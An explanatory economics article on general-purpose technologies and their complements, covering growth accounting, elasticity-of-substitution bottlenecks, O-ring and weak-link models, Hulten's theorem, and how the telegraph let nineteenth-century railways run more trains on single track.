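# Complementary general-purpose technologies: why some technologies need partners before they pay off

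## General-purpose technologies, complements and productivity

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that makes other inventions more worthwhile. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Economists study them because a handful appear to have driven long stretches of economic growth, and because much of that growth came decades after the first working machine. Part of the delay arose because these technologies needed partners (other technologies, supporting inventions, infrastructure, or new organisation and skills) before they yielded their main gains. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved on power, but one who also rebuilt the factory around many small motors could get far more output from the same workforce. Railways, motor vehicles and computers have similar histories.

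### Three traits

In *General Purpose Technologies*, the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) defined the category in the form that most later work uses. They objected that growth models treated all technical change alike, which left no way to distinguish the arrival of the microprocessor from that of "yet another electronic gadget". They proposed three traits that identify the most important technologies, and the electric motor has all three.

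General-purpose technologies are used in many industries. The electric motor, for example, supplies continuous rotary motion, which many production processes need. This was hard to foresee because sewing, polishing and cutting were done by hand, and few people would have thought of using a turning shaft for them. General-purpose technologies also keep improving. Over the first three decades of the twentieth century, the price of electric power in the United States fell steadily and motors became more efficient. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the horsepower in American factories at the start of the century and more than 80% by 1930.

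The remaining trait, innovational complementarity, sets general-purpose technologies apart. Improving such a technology raises the return to inventing in the industries that use it, and inventions in those industries raise the return to improving the technology. A steam engine drove its factory through belts and shafts, so the machines that drew the most power had to stand near the engine, regardless of the order of the work. Small electric motors removed that constraint, which made it worthwhile for engineers to design a different kind of factory. Following the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that the motor's contribution to productivity went far beyond the saving on power.

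Industries that use a general-purpose technology and invent around it are called application sectors. Their inventions enlarge the market for the technology, which gives its makers more reason to improve it, and those improvements open up more applications. This mutual dependence can also hold both sides back. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, makers and users invent too little and too late if they deal only through arm's-length sales.

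Ordinary inventions have no such loop. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were adopting it. Once the market was full, output per hour stayed higher, but its growth rate fell back. A general-purpose technology can sustain growth for longer because users keep finding new uses for it. The three traits are still the usual test, and *AI and the Economy* (2026) applies them almost unchanged and concludes that artificial intelligence meets all three.

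### Productivity and growth accounting

Most claims about these technologies are claims about productivity, which has two common measures. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all measured inputs combined, in the simplest version labour and capital. The economic historian Alexander Field explains both with the example of a bakery in *Productivity*, his 2008 entry for Econlib's online encyclopedia. The bakery's output is its value added, the revenue left after paying for flour, fuel and other purchases, because the flour is the miller's output.

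Growth accounting splits output growth into the parts due to labour, to capital and to TFP. Suppose the bakery's output grows by 4% in a year, its hours by 1% and its capital by 3%, and that wages take 70% of its income and capital the other 30%. Those income shares serve as the weights:

TFP growth = 4% − (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 3%) = 2.4%

Output grew by 4% and hours worked by 1%, so labour productivity grew by 3%. Capital deepening, which means more equipment per hour of work, contributed 0.6 points of that (0.3 × the 2-point gap between capital growth and hours growth). The other 2.4 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

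Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth that growth in inputs doesn't account for, so economists often call it "the residual". By Field's figures, output in the United States rose 32% between 1929 and 1941 while neither hours worked nor capital increased measurably, so the whole gain counts as TFP growth. Field reads this as the result of better ways of turning inputs into output, but calls the measure crude.

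The contributions of complementary technologies are also hard to measure separately. If a bakery buys a better oven, the accounts record it as capital. If the baker then rearranges the benches so that dough moves straight into the oven, the gain from the rearrangement shows up as TFP. Yet each change might have achieved little without the other. The arithmetic still adds up, but the two figures don't measure the separate contributions of the oven and the layout.

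### Complements and partners

Two things are complements when having more of one raises the gain from having more of the other, as with locomotives and track. They are substitutes when having more of one lowers that gain. For example, a railway between two towns is worth less if a good canal already joins them. Most pairs are complements to some degree and in some uses, so how strongly they complement each other matters as much as whether they do.

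Technologies can be complements in use or in invention. Two existing technologies are complements in use if they are worth more together, as a bank's mainframe computer was worth more with software for processing transactions. Technologies are complements in invention if improving one makes it more worthwhile to develop the other. As computing became cheaper, for example, more banking tasks justified the cost of writing software for them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg note that banks wrote most of this software themselves and changed their operating procedures to suit it.

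Two technologies can be complementary in use without being complementary in invention. A car is worth more to an owner who has a garage, but a better engine gives people little reason to design a better garage. Bringing such a pair together produces a one-time gain, whereas if the technologies are also complementary in invention, each improvement can lead to further improvements.

The partners that a technology may need fall into four kinds:

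- Another general-purpose technology: the electronic computer runs on electricity.
- A supporting invention: the steam turbine made it practical to generate electricity on a large scale.
- Infrastructure: the motor vehicle needed surfaced roads and places to buy fuel.
- Organisation and skills: factories with electric motors needed new layouts, and engineers who could plan them.

The boundary between a technology and its complements is partly a matter of choice. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2018) define electricity as the knowledge of how to generate and distribute current, and count the dynamo, the transformer and the transmission line as parts of it. They treat the steam turbine as a separate, complementary technology. Someone who drew the boundary around the whole power station would call the turbine a component rather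 than a complement.

Users do much of the work of developing a technology's complements. In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) named this work co-invention. It includes inventing the new products, processes and job designs that users need to benefit from the technology. Co-invention is uncertain, and they warn that it can become a bottleneck that limits the gains however fast the hardware improves.

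In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe research by David Dranove and colleagues on hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Larger hospitals, and hospitals in cities with many health-technology workers, were more likely to cut their costs after adoption, though the savings took several years to appear. Hospitals without such workers nearby saw little benefit and still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption. Big-city hospitals differ from others in more than their access to these workers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of skills, but it fits the view that buying the technology is easier than using it well.

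Agrawal and colleagues caution against attributing every delay in adoption to the cost of co-invention. A firm with little need for what a technology provides, such as power from steam or communication from the internet, has good reason not to adopt it.

Successful co-invention creates lasting assets, such as a redesigned process, a trained workforce or a piece of software. These assets yield output for years, as machines do, but they have no physical form, so economists call them intangible capital. A firm may spend heavily on them, yet much of the spending appears in its accounts as ordinary wages and fees. This makes intangible capital easy to overlook, both as a cost of adopting a technology and as an asset that adoption creates.

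### From steam to the computer

The technologies in this history overlapped, and each began with a narrow use. The dates below mark early working forms and later signs of wide use.

| Technology | Early landmarks | Wider use |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Newcomen's mine pump, 1712; Watt's patent, 1769 | Spread of high-pressure engines after 1850 |
| Railway | Stockton and Darlington line, 1825; Liverpool and Manchester line, 1830 | National networks from the mid-nineteenth century |
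| Telegraph | Cooke and Wheatstone's patent, 1837; Morse's Washington–Baltimore line, 1844 | Lasting transatlantic service from 1866 |
| Electricity | Practical dynamo, 1867; light bulbs, 1879 | Most US factory power by 1930 |
| Motor vehicle | Benz's patent, 1886; Ford's Model T, 1908 | Mass ownership in the United States in the 1920s |
| Computer | ENIAC, 1945; first commercial microprocessor, 1971 | Personal computers in the 1980s; commercial internet in the 1990s |

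The gap between the columns varies widely. Power stations were running in New York and London by the early 1880s, but according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. Cars spread faster once they were cheap. American car registrations rose from 6.7 million in 1919 to 23.1 million in 1929, according to Field's entry.

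The start and end dates of a technological era are less certain than the dates of single inventions. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, date electrification in the United States from 1894 to 1930 and the era of information technology from 1971 onwards. Bekar and colleagues object that many inventions since 1930 depend on electricity, so its era has not ended. They say only that the computer became a general-purpose technology some time between 1950, when it clearly was not one, and 1990, when it clearly was.

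### The dispute over the category

Scholars differ on how many technologies count as general-purpose. Bresnahan's handbook survey *General Purpose Technologies* (2010) treats steam, electricity and computers as the classical cases. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted 24, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. By their definition, a general-purpose technology is a single recognisable technology that begins with much room for improvement, comes into wide use, acquires many uses and has many spillovers, meaning effects on other technologies and activities. Their list includes ships, railways, the printing press and factory production, which is a way of organising work.

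Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations*, found the definition of a general-purpose technology hard to apply. Such a technology is complementary with a lot of other techniques, but "how many is a lot the reader must decide". The screw goes into almost every mechanical device, yet it is not on the book's list. He also saw a confusion between two senses of "general". Electric power is an input into making many other goods, whereas a ship produces one output, transport, that has many uses.

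In a later review, the book's three authors made their definition stricter, and it now requires six characteristics. The technology must complement the technologies that support it, those it makes possible, and others that transform economic, social or political life. It must also have no close substitutes, have a wide range of applications, and have evolved from crude beginnings. On Mokyr's second point they offer two definitions, identical except that one requires "many uses" and the other only that the technology be "widely used" across most of the economy. They prefer the broader version, which includes the railway and the motor vehicle, partly because they want to study how several general-purpose technologies interact, and a list of only two or three in all of history would leave little interaction to study.

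In *A Great Leap Forward* (2011), a history of American growth in the 1930s, Alexander Field questioned whether economic history needs the concept of a general-purpose technology at all. Generality is a poor guide to importance, since the cotton gin had a single purpose and arguably large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and hardly any effect. Field also doubted that the histories of steam, electricity and information technology have enough in common to justify one category, and complained that people who use the concept get the history wrong. The dynamo, for example, had been under development for decades, and in Field's account the critical step towards commercial electric power was the steam turbine.

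Bekar and colleagues concede that their own book put too much weight on the dynamo of 1867, but reply that a general-purpose technology is an evolving body of knowledge, which no single device can represent. The felt-tipped pen fails their test because it has close substitutes. Their theory allows special-purpose inventions to have large effects, so the cotton gin is not a counterexample. They answer the objection about the blurred boundary by pointing out that economists find the terms monopoly and oligopoly useful without a sharp line between them.

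The answer about the pen is more convincing than the criterion behind it, that a general-purpose technology has "no close substitutes". That standard is hard for the railway to meet, since canals and coastal shipping could carry some of the same traffic, yet the same authors count the railway as a general-purpose technology.

Attempts to settle the matter with data have raised the question of what the category predicts. In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas found that later patents citing electrical inventions came from a narrower range of fields than those citing some other inventions, including chemical ones. They concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues argue persuasively in reply that citations are a poor measure of technical dependence. A patent for a washing machine need not cite electrical inventions, and much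 of the redesign of factories around electric motors was never patented.

In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found that its spread brought no general boost to productivity and that gains varied widely between countries.

That result is a serious problem for anyone who defines general-purpose technologies by their effects, as Jovanovic and Rousseau do when they require a "protracted aggregate impact". Bekar and colleagues define them by technical characteristics alone. Their example is the laser, which is used in places from hospitals to shop checkouts but fitted into the existing economy without much upheaval. They grant that the first models to build on Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's predicted a slowdown followed by a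 surge. Most later models, including Carlaw and Lipsey's own, make that pattern depend on circumstances, so research has to establish whether a surge follows in a given country.

This reply preserves the concept but weakens it as an explanation of growth. Bekar and colleagues hold that evidence can confirm that a technology is general-purpose but can hardly ever rule it out, and a label so hard to refute explains little by itself. They allow that the concept "may or may not be useful to economic historians" and defend it mainly as a tool for building models. If the payoff depends on partners, gains should vary anyway, since countries that adopt the same motor can differ in their factories, skills and power networks.

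## How a missing partner limits the gain from a better technology

Two firms can buy the same machine and gain very different amounts from it. The gain depends on how strongly the machine and its partners complement each other, and on how easily a firm can manage without a partner it lacks. A tenfold improvement in a technology may raise output fourfold, less than twofold or not at all, depending on how replaceable the partner is.

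### A test for complements

Suppose a payoff f, such as output or profit, depends on two things, a and b. Let a′ be a higher level of a, and b′ a higher level of b. The two are complements if

f(a′, b′) − f(a, b′) ≥ f(a′, b) − f(a, b)

The left side is the gain from raising a when b is high, and the right side is the same gain when b is low. When the left side is larger, doing more of one thing increases the returns to doing more of the other, as Milgrom and Roberts (1994) put it in *Complementarities and Systems*. If the two sides are equal, a and b don't affect each other's returns. If the right side is larger, they are substitutes.

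Rearranging the terms gives the same test with a and b swapped, so complementarity is always mutual. For example, if better roads raise the gain from faster cars, then faster cars also raise the gain from better roads. The test also implies that raising both together gains at least as much as the sum of the separate gains.

The test works for yes-or-no choices as well as for quantities. Suppose new machines would reduce a factory's annual profit by $1 million under its old layout, which doesn't suit them. Changing only the layout would also reduce profit by $1 million, but making both changes would raise it by $3 million. The machines therefore lose $1 million under the old layout and add $4 million under the new one. An owner who tries each change separately sees only losses and may give up.

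Milgrom and Roberts used this reasoning to interpret the results of companies outside Japan that copied Japanese management. Those that adopted single practices often did poorly, while some that adopted many at about the same time did well. Their essay does not test this interpretation statistically. The same logic could explain why costs rose and stayed higher at hospitals that adopted electronic records without skilled workers nearby.

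### A tenfold improvement in one of two inputs

The test identifies complements but doesn't measure how much a missing partner holds back output. Economists use the elasticity of substitution for that, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 0.5, if the price of input A falls by 10% relative to the price of input B, buyers raise their use of A relative to B by only about 5%.

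A production function is a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. The constant-elasticity version with two equally weighted inputs is

Y = (½Aʳ + ½Bʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(AB), and when σ is 0, output equals the smaller input. A and B both start at 1, so output does too. The table shows what happens to output when A rises to 10 while B stays at 1, and how much doubling B would then add.

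| Elasticity | Output when A = 10, B = 1 | Ceiling on output if only A improves | Gain from doubling B when A = 1 | Gain from doubling B when A = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.33 | None | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 3.16 | None | 0.41 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.52 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The case of 0.5 is easy to work by hand. There r = −1, and the formula simplifies to

Y = 2AB/(A + B)

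With A at 10 and B at 1, output is 20/11, or 1.82. Raising A to 100 while B stays at 1 increases output only to 200/101, or 1.98, and output stays below 2 however good A becomes. With A and B both at 10, output is 200/20, or 10.

This formula also gives the average speed of a journey with two legs of equal length. Suppose a traveller spends an hour on a train and then an hour on a coach. A train ten times as fast cuts the trip from 120 minutes to 66, which multiplies the average speed by 1.82. Even an instantaneous train would only double the average speed, because the hour on the coach would remain. If the coach were ten times as fast too, the trip would take 12 minutes.

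A better technology also raises the reward for supplying its missing partner. In this example, improving the train makes a faster coach more valuable. Doubling B adds 0.33 to output when A is 1 (from 1 to 1.33) and 1.52 when A is 10 (from 1.82 to 3.33).

Every row of the table passes Milgrom and Roberts's test for complements, including the row with an elasticity of 2. But improving A alone runs into a ceiling only when the elasticity is below 1. Many economists call inputs complements only in that case, which is a stricter standard than the test. Passing the test is therefore not enough to establish a bottleneck, because the partner must also be hard to replace.

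As in the factory example, new machines in the wrong layout can leave a firm worse off than before. In the constant-elasticity formula, more of an input never reduces output, so the formula leaves out this harm.

### O-rings and weak links

Real production needs far more than two inputs. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components, exploded because cold weather caused its O-rings, a set of rubber seals, to malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production on cases like this. A product requires n tasks, and each task has a quality q between 0 and 1, the share of the product's full value that survives that task. Leaving capital aside, expected output is

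y = nB × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is output per worker if everyone performs perfectly. Because the qualities multiply, small shortfalls add up quickly. Ten tasks at a quality of 0.95 deliver 60% of full value, while ten at 0.8 deliver only 11%.

The value of improving one task depends on the quality of the others. Suppose a new machine raises one task's quality from 0.5 to 1. The machine adds 32% of the product's full value if the other nine tasks are at 0.95, but under 7% if they are at 0.8. A firm also can't make up for poor quality by hiring more workers, because the model assumes that two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

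Kremer thought his model could help explain why countries with the same machines produce such different amounts. He cited Gregory Clark's research on early twentieth-century cotton mills, which used the same equipment around the world. One New England worker did the work of 1.5 British workers, 2.3 German workers, or nearly six workers in Greece, Japan, India or China. In the model, modest differences in skill at each task could multiply into gaps that large. Kremer acknowledged that such gaps may have several causes, so the mills only illustrate the model.

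The economist Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for a related idea, that a problem at any point in a production chain can reduce output. He applied it to poor countries in *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* and to computers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A desktop machine now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

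The limit has a different source in each model. In Kremer's model, no task can be done better than perfectly, so improving a task that already stands at 0.95, where 1 is perfect, raises output by about 5% at most. In the weak-link model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a task can improve without limit, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so total output would stay finite even with unlimited amounts of every task except one.

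In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can still replace people within a task. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, later with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. But someone or something must also plant the seed, and no amount of tilling can substitute for that. A technology can therefore replace the workers who did one task and complement those who do the next.

With many inputs, the ceiling also depends on the improving input's share of the economy. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). If an input with a 2% share became 100 million times more abundant, output would rise by about 45% under the constant-elasticity formula with an elasticity of 1, but by only about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5. The assumed elasticity matters far more here than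 the exact size of the improvement.

### Small improvements and large ones

A theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978 seems to make these details unnecessary. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, explains it with oil. If oil producers become 1% less efficient, the loss of total output is 1% multiplied by their sales relative to GDP. With oil sales at 2% of GDP, that is a loss of 0.02%. In general, for a small change,

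% change in total output = (producer's sales ÷ GDP) × % change in producer's efficiency

The theorem assumes perfect competition. Each producer's share is based on all its sales, including sales to other firms, so the shares for a whole economy can add up to more than 100%. If the theorem applies, nobody needs to know what the producer's partners are or how easily customers could switch to something else.

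*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows that this simplicity is misleading for large changes. Its opening example compares Walmart with electricity production, each of which had sales of about 4% of American GDP. A small loss of efficiency would do equal damage in either, but a large one would be much worse in electricity production, because other industries would struggle to find a substitute for electricity.

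In the example with two inputs, A and B each start with half of all spending, so a 1% improvement in A raises output by 0.5%. If A's share stayed at one half through a tenfold improvement, output would reach 3.16, as it does when the elasticity is 1. But at an elasticity of 0.5, A's share falls to 9% and output reaches only 1.82. At an elasticity of 2, its share rises to 76% and output reaches 4.33. Baqaee and Farhi prove that, in general, the correction to Hulten's theorem depends on how a producer's sales share changes as its productivity changes.

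When inputs are hard to replace, losses therefore hurt more than equal improvements help. At an elasticity of 0.5, cutting A to a tenth of its starting level reduces output by 82%. If A's share stayed constant at one half, output would fall by 68%.

The oil shocks of the 1970s are an example of a loss rather than a gain. Embargoes and revolution disrupted supply, and Baqaee reports that oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the shocks reduced world output by 0.61% when they account for the observed rise in oil's share, compared with 0.23% when they ignore it.

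The same reasoning applies over decades to inputs that improve slowly. William Baumol pointed out in 1967 that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take up a growing share of the economy, which pulls down its average growth. This is known as Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this shift reduced cumulative US total factor productivity (TFP) growth by 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014.

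### Why a successful technology's share can shrink

A technology's share of spending can thus shrink because the technology has improved so much. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) explain why in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. As a good becomes abundant, its price falls. If the elasticity is below 1, buyers don't increase their purchases enough to make up for the lower price, so spending on the good falls relative to spending on everything else. Growth then depends more and more on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

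Diane Coyle (2026) gives electricity as an example in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*. In the mid-nineteenth century, a person had to work about three hours to buy an hour of comfortable reading light. By the late twentieth century, it took less than half a second of work. Yet electricity generation is only about 2% of GDP in the United Kingdom, and printing, another technology that transformed society, is 0.5%. Coyle describes both as fundamental but no longer driving growth.

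A technology's small share is a good guide to the value of its next small improvement, but it understates what the technology is worth altogether. At an elasticity of 0.5, once A has reached 10, a further 1% improvement in A adds only about 0.09% to output, yet output would drop by 45% if A fell back to 1. This gap is one reason why it is hard to divide the credit for growth between a technology and its partners.

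Computers show a similar pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. They take this as evidence of an elasticity below 1. The evidence is suggestive, but spending shares also shift for other reasons. Baqaee and Farhi note that people buy a different mix of goods as they become richer, which can change shares even if relative prices stay the same.

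A technology's share can also rise when it takes over more tasks. Aghion and colleagues describe how falling prices reduce the share of automated goods while automating more goods raises it. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Almost everything is eventually automated, but automated goods settle at about a third of GDP. Labour still earns the other two thirds because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive.

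Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at their actual pace, 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. This fits the idea that better machines achieve little when confined to the same tasks. The estimate is very uncertain because it assumes an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, and because Jones and Tonetti dated the automation of tasks by asking an AI research tool, which they call a "heroic measurement".

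### Ways round a bottleneck

All these ceilings assume that the scarce input stays scarce and hard to replace, but in practice people respond to a bottleneck. The quickest response may be to move workers towards it, which eases the bottleneck but doesn't remove it. Suppose one worker makes A and another makes B, both can divide their time between the two, and the elasticity is 0.5. When A becomes ten times easier to make, the best plan is to spend about three quarters of all working time on B. By Baqaee and Farhi's formula for an economy with fully mobile labour, output then reaches 2.31 instead of 1.82, and the ceiling rises from 2 to 4.

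Over longer periods, users can also find replacements for the scarce input. If the elasticity rose from 0.5 to 2, output would rise from 1.82 to 4.33 with A still at 10 and B still at 1. The bottleneck would then be temporary, so it matters whether elasticities are higher in the long run.

Energy appears to be a strong complement to other inputs in the short run. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, found that American data imply a very low short-run elasticity of substitution between energy and the combination of capital and labour. They put it close to zero in the working-paper version. But energy-saving inventions increased sharply when the oil shocks began, and the estimates imply considerable substitution in the long run. World oil sales fell back to around 1% of GDP by the late 1990s, according to Baqaee's figures,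 though either cheaper oil or thriftier use could explain the fall.

Peter and Ruane (2022), in *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability*, used something closer to an experiment. In the early 1990s India permanently cut its import tariffs by different amounts for different goods, which changed the relative prices that factories paid for materials. Over the long run, factories switched readily among eight broad categories of material, with an elasticity well above 1 (4.3 in an earlier version of the paper). They switched much less over shorter periods or when price changes were temporary. The earlier version also calculated that these elasticities made the national gain from a 50% productivity rise in a single manufacturing sector 47% larger on average.

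However, Peter and Ruane found long-run elasticities below 1 between energy, materials and services. A factory can often replace one material with another, but it can't so easily replace electricity with steel. Estimates for capital and labour are also mostly below 1. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) estimates the elasticity for American manufacturing from data on individual plants, allowing for changes within plants and shifts of production between them. Jones and Tonetti cite its range as 0.5 to 0.7, alongside a survey of many studies that favours 0.3. They point out that these figures should overstate the elasticity between individual tasks, because firms can respond to a change in wages by automating more tasks.

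The evidence therefore supports higher elasticities in the long run, but not the disappearance of bottlenecks. None of these studies measures the elasticity between a general-purpose technology and a partner such as a road network or a redesigned factory. Those pairs are more like electricity and steel than like two kinds of material, which suggests that a missing partner is hard to replace. The energy case also shows that getting round a bottleneck can require invention, since much of the adjustment came from new energy-saving technology rather than from switching to inputs that were already available.

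## Railways and the telegraph

On a single-track railway, trains running in opposite directions can pass only at a siding, a short second track where one train waits while the other goes by. In the 1840s American railways kept trains from meeting elsewhere on the line without a way to send messages faster than a train. The electric telegraph, which sends coded pulses of current along a wire, later let them run more trains on the same track.

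### Running by timetable

The printed timetable fixed where and when trains would meet. A crew that reached its meeting place waited for the opposing train before going on. Trains going the same way left each station a set number of minutes apart, a method called the time interval. As long as every train kept time, no crew needed to know where any other train was.

A late train upset this arrangement. Dunbar, in *Railroad Operations Before the Telegraph*, quotes the Michigan Central Railroad's 1852 rules for its crews. If the opposing train had not appeared by departure time, the waiting train stayed another thirty minutes. It could then leave, but had to keep thirty minutes behind its timetable from there on. Because the delay was fixed, other crews could still work out where the train ought to be. Once both trains were more than half an hour late, they could no longer do so, and each crew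 had to send a man ahead around the curves with a flag, or a red light at night.

Suppose a breakdown delays an eastbound train by three hours. The westbound train waits half an hour at the meeting place, then follows a man on foot slowly round each bend, although the track ahead may be empty for many miles. It then arrives late at its next meeting places, delaying trains that were never near the breakdown.

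### Moving the meeting point

The best-known American attempt to do better took place on the Erie Railroad in New York State. RailsWest's *Telegraph Enables More Flexible Train Order Operation* retells the story from Edward Mott's history of the company. Charles Minot, the superintendent, was on a westbound train at Turner's station, waiting for an eastbound train from Goshen, fourteen miles away. He telegraphed Goshen and learned that the other train had not yet left. He ordered the agent there to hold it, then gave his own engineer (the driver) a written order to run to Goshen without waiting. The engineer refused because the order broke the rules that kept him safe, so Minot drove the train to Goshen himself while the engineer sat in the rearmost seat of the last car.

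Forty years later this improvisation had become routine. *The Train Wire* (1891), a handbook by Anderson, a former superintendent on the Pennsylvania Railroad, describes how it worked. Suppose train No. 5 has priority but is running late, and train No. 4 would have to wait for it at a siding.

1. Telegraph operators at the stations report the trains as they pass. From these reports a dispatcher in a central office sees that No. 5 is late.
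2. The dispatcher chooses a siding further along No. 4's route, at Alton, which No. 4 can reach in time.
3. He telegraphs one message to stations that the two trains have yet to pass: "Trains No. 4 and No. 5 will meet at Alton."
4. Operators at those stations stop the trains by signal and give each conductor and engineer a written copy.
5. No. 4 runs on to Alton, and neither train goes beyond it until both have arrived.

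Railways took decades to settle the wording of telegraphic train orders. In 1869 the usual order directed one train to run to a named station "regardless of" another, according to Scientific American's *How Trains are Moved by Telegraphic Signals*. The opposing train received a separate order in different words, so a hurried dispatcher could name two different meeting places and cause a collision. To guard against this, railways had operators read each order aloud to the crew, had the crew telegraph back what they understood it to mean, and allowed only one person at a time to issue orders for a division of the line.

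Anderson argued for giving both trains identically worded orders, which could be sent in one transmission. Few railways did this when his first edition came out in 1883. By 1891 a standard code that included the practice covered 70,000 miles of American line. This was co-invention, since the railways had to work out for themselves how to use the telegraph safely. It took a generation longer than putting up the poles.

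### British practice and the first dates

British railways used the telegraph earlier, though the date depends on what counts as use. The Science Museum Group's *Single-needle block instrument* credits the inventor William Fothergill Cooke with first applying it to railway traffic in 1837. The University of Salford dates its first formal adoption to 1839, when the Great Western Railway installed 13 miles of it out of Paddington for £3,270. *Historical Sketch*, a chapter on signalling from a Victorian manual, begins in 1840 with the Blackwall Railway in London. The railway's stationary engines hauled carriages by rope, and the engine-driver needed to know that every carriage had gripped the rope before he started.

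Control of trains on a single track followed a few years later. Cooke proposed it in his 1842 pamphlet *Telegraphic Railways*, whose subtitle recommended "the Single Way" for its "Safety, Economy, and Efficiency" under telegraphic control. His plan divided a line into sections and let no train enter a section until the previous train had left it. The line between Norwich and Yarmouth began using the plan in 1844, with five sections. When a train left Yarmouth, the man at Reedham, the next station, turned a needle to show that the section was occupied, and instruments at every other station showed the same. When the train arrived, he released the needle and signalled the train onward.

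This became known as the block system. It separates trains by distance, whereas the time-interval method was safe only if the train in front kept moving. American train orders instead changed the timetable while trains were running. Anderson thought central dispatching suited American circumstances better than European station-to-station control. He didn't specify the circumstances, but cost was probably one, since a long line with few trains would have needed a signalman and instruments for every section.

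Accounts of the first American train order disagree about its date and where the train was heading. Scientific American's article gives 1850. Mott's witness, a retired conductor, remembered the autumn of 1851, and an extract from Edward Hungerford's 1945 history of the Erie, published as *What hath God wrought* (2019), gives 22 September 1851. The later year has more support, though none of the accounts was written at the time. Either way, Britain had a telegraph-controlled single line at least five years before the United States.

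British railways did not all follow quickly. Kieve (1973) judges that the telegraph was indispensable on single lines and through tunnels by 1846, and the London Museum's *How the telegraph took off in Victorian London* says it ran along 1,600 km of railway by 1848. Yet *Historical Sketch* says the time interval was still widely used decades later. The Norwich equipment was expensive because every station needed an instrument for every section. Staff also found the instruments hard to learn. In 1862 the engineer William Preece responded with an instrument that looked like the signals outside, with a miniature arm that the signalman worked by a miniature lever. Rival makers soon copied the idea.

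### The saving in track

Without the telegraph, the obvious way to carry more trains was to lay a second track. In an encyclopedia entry on the telegraph industry, the economist Nonnenmacher reports an estimate that double-tracking the American railway system in 1893 would have cost $957 million. Western Union, which then dominated the American telegraph, had a book capitalisation of $123 million that year. Nonnenmacher doesn't say who made the estimate, but the argument that the telegraph saved capital is Alexander Field's. In *The Magnetic Telegraph, Price and Quantity Data, and the New Management* (1992), Field argues that the telegraph's most certain benefit was to let firms manage with less physical capital. He gives single-track railways as an example in a later essay, *Communications*.

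A yearly figure is more useful, because track lasts for decades. At 5% interest, capital of $957 million costs about $48 million a year before maintenance. The figure would be $38 million at 4% and $67 million at 7%. By comparison, 5% interest on Western Union's capital comes to about $6 million a year. The saving also looks large beside what people paid for telegrams. Going by Nonnenmacher's figures for 1900 (63.2 million messages at an average of 30 cents), Western Union's customers spent about $19 million that year.

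The comparison of $957 million with $123 million is crude. Western Union's wires mostly served businesses with no trains to run, so only part of their cost belongs in the comparison. But the capital figure also leaves out the wages of the many skilled people needed to dispatch trains by telegraph. Scientific American's article put telegraphers' pay at $60 to $125 a month in 1869. At the lower rate, $48 million would have paid about 66,000 of them for a year. Book values are also a weak guide to what the network cost to build. Gallman and Rhode, in *Communication and Electric Utilities*, warn that early ones are unreliable because mergers were frequent before 1870, and the values often recorded the price of buying a company.

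A more serious difficulty is that railways without a telegraph would not have laid a second track along every mile. Anderson claimed only that some railways could not have moved their heavy traffic without large additions to their track. A timetable and crews willing to wait were enough where few trains ran. Railways also had several cheaper alternatives to a complete second track.

Railways could have built more sidings, which would have shortened the distance between places where trains could meet. But a crew at a siding would still not have known whether the next stretch was clear, and sidings were worth more with the telegraph than without it. The introduction to Anderson's book describes overlapping sidings with numbered switches. Dispatchers could name these switches in their orders to pass heavy traffic on a single track.

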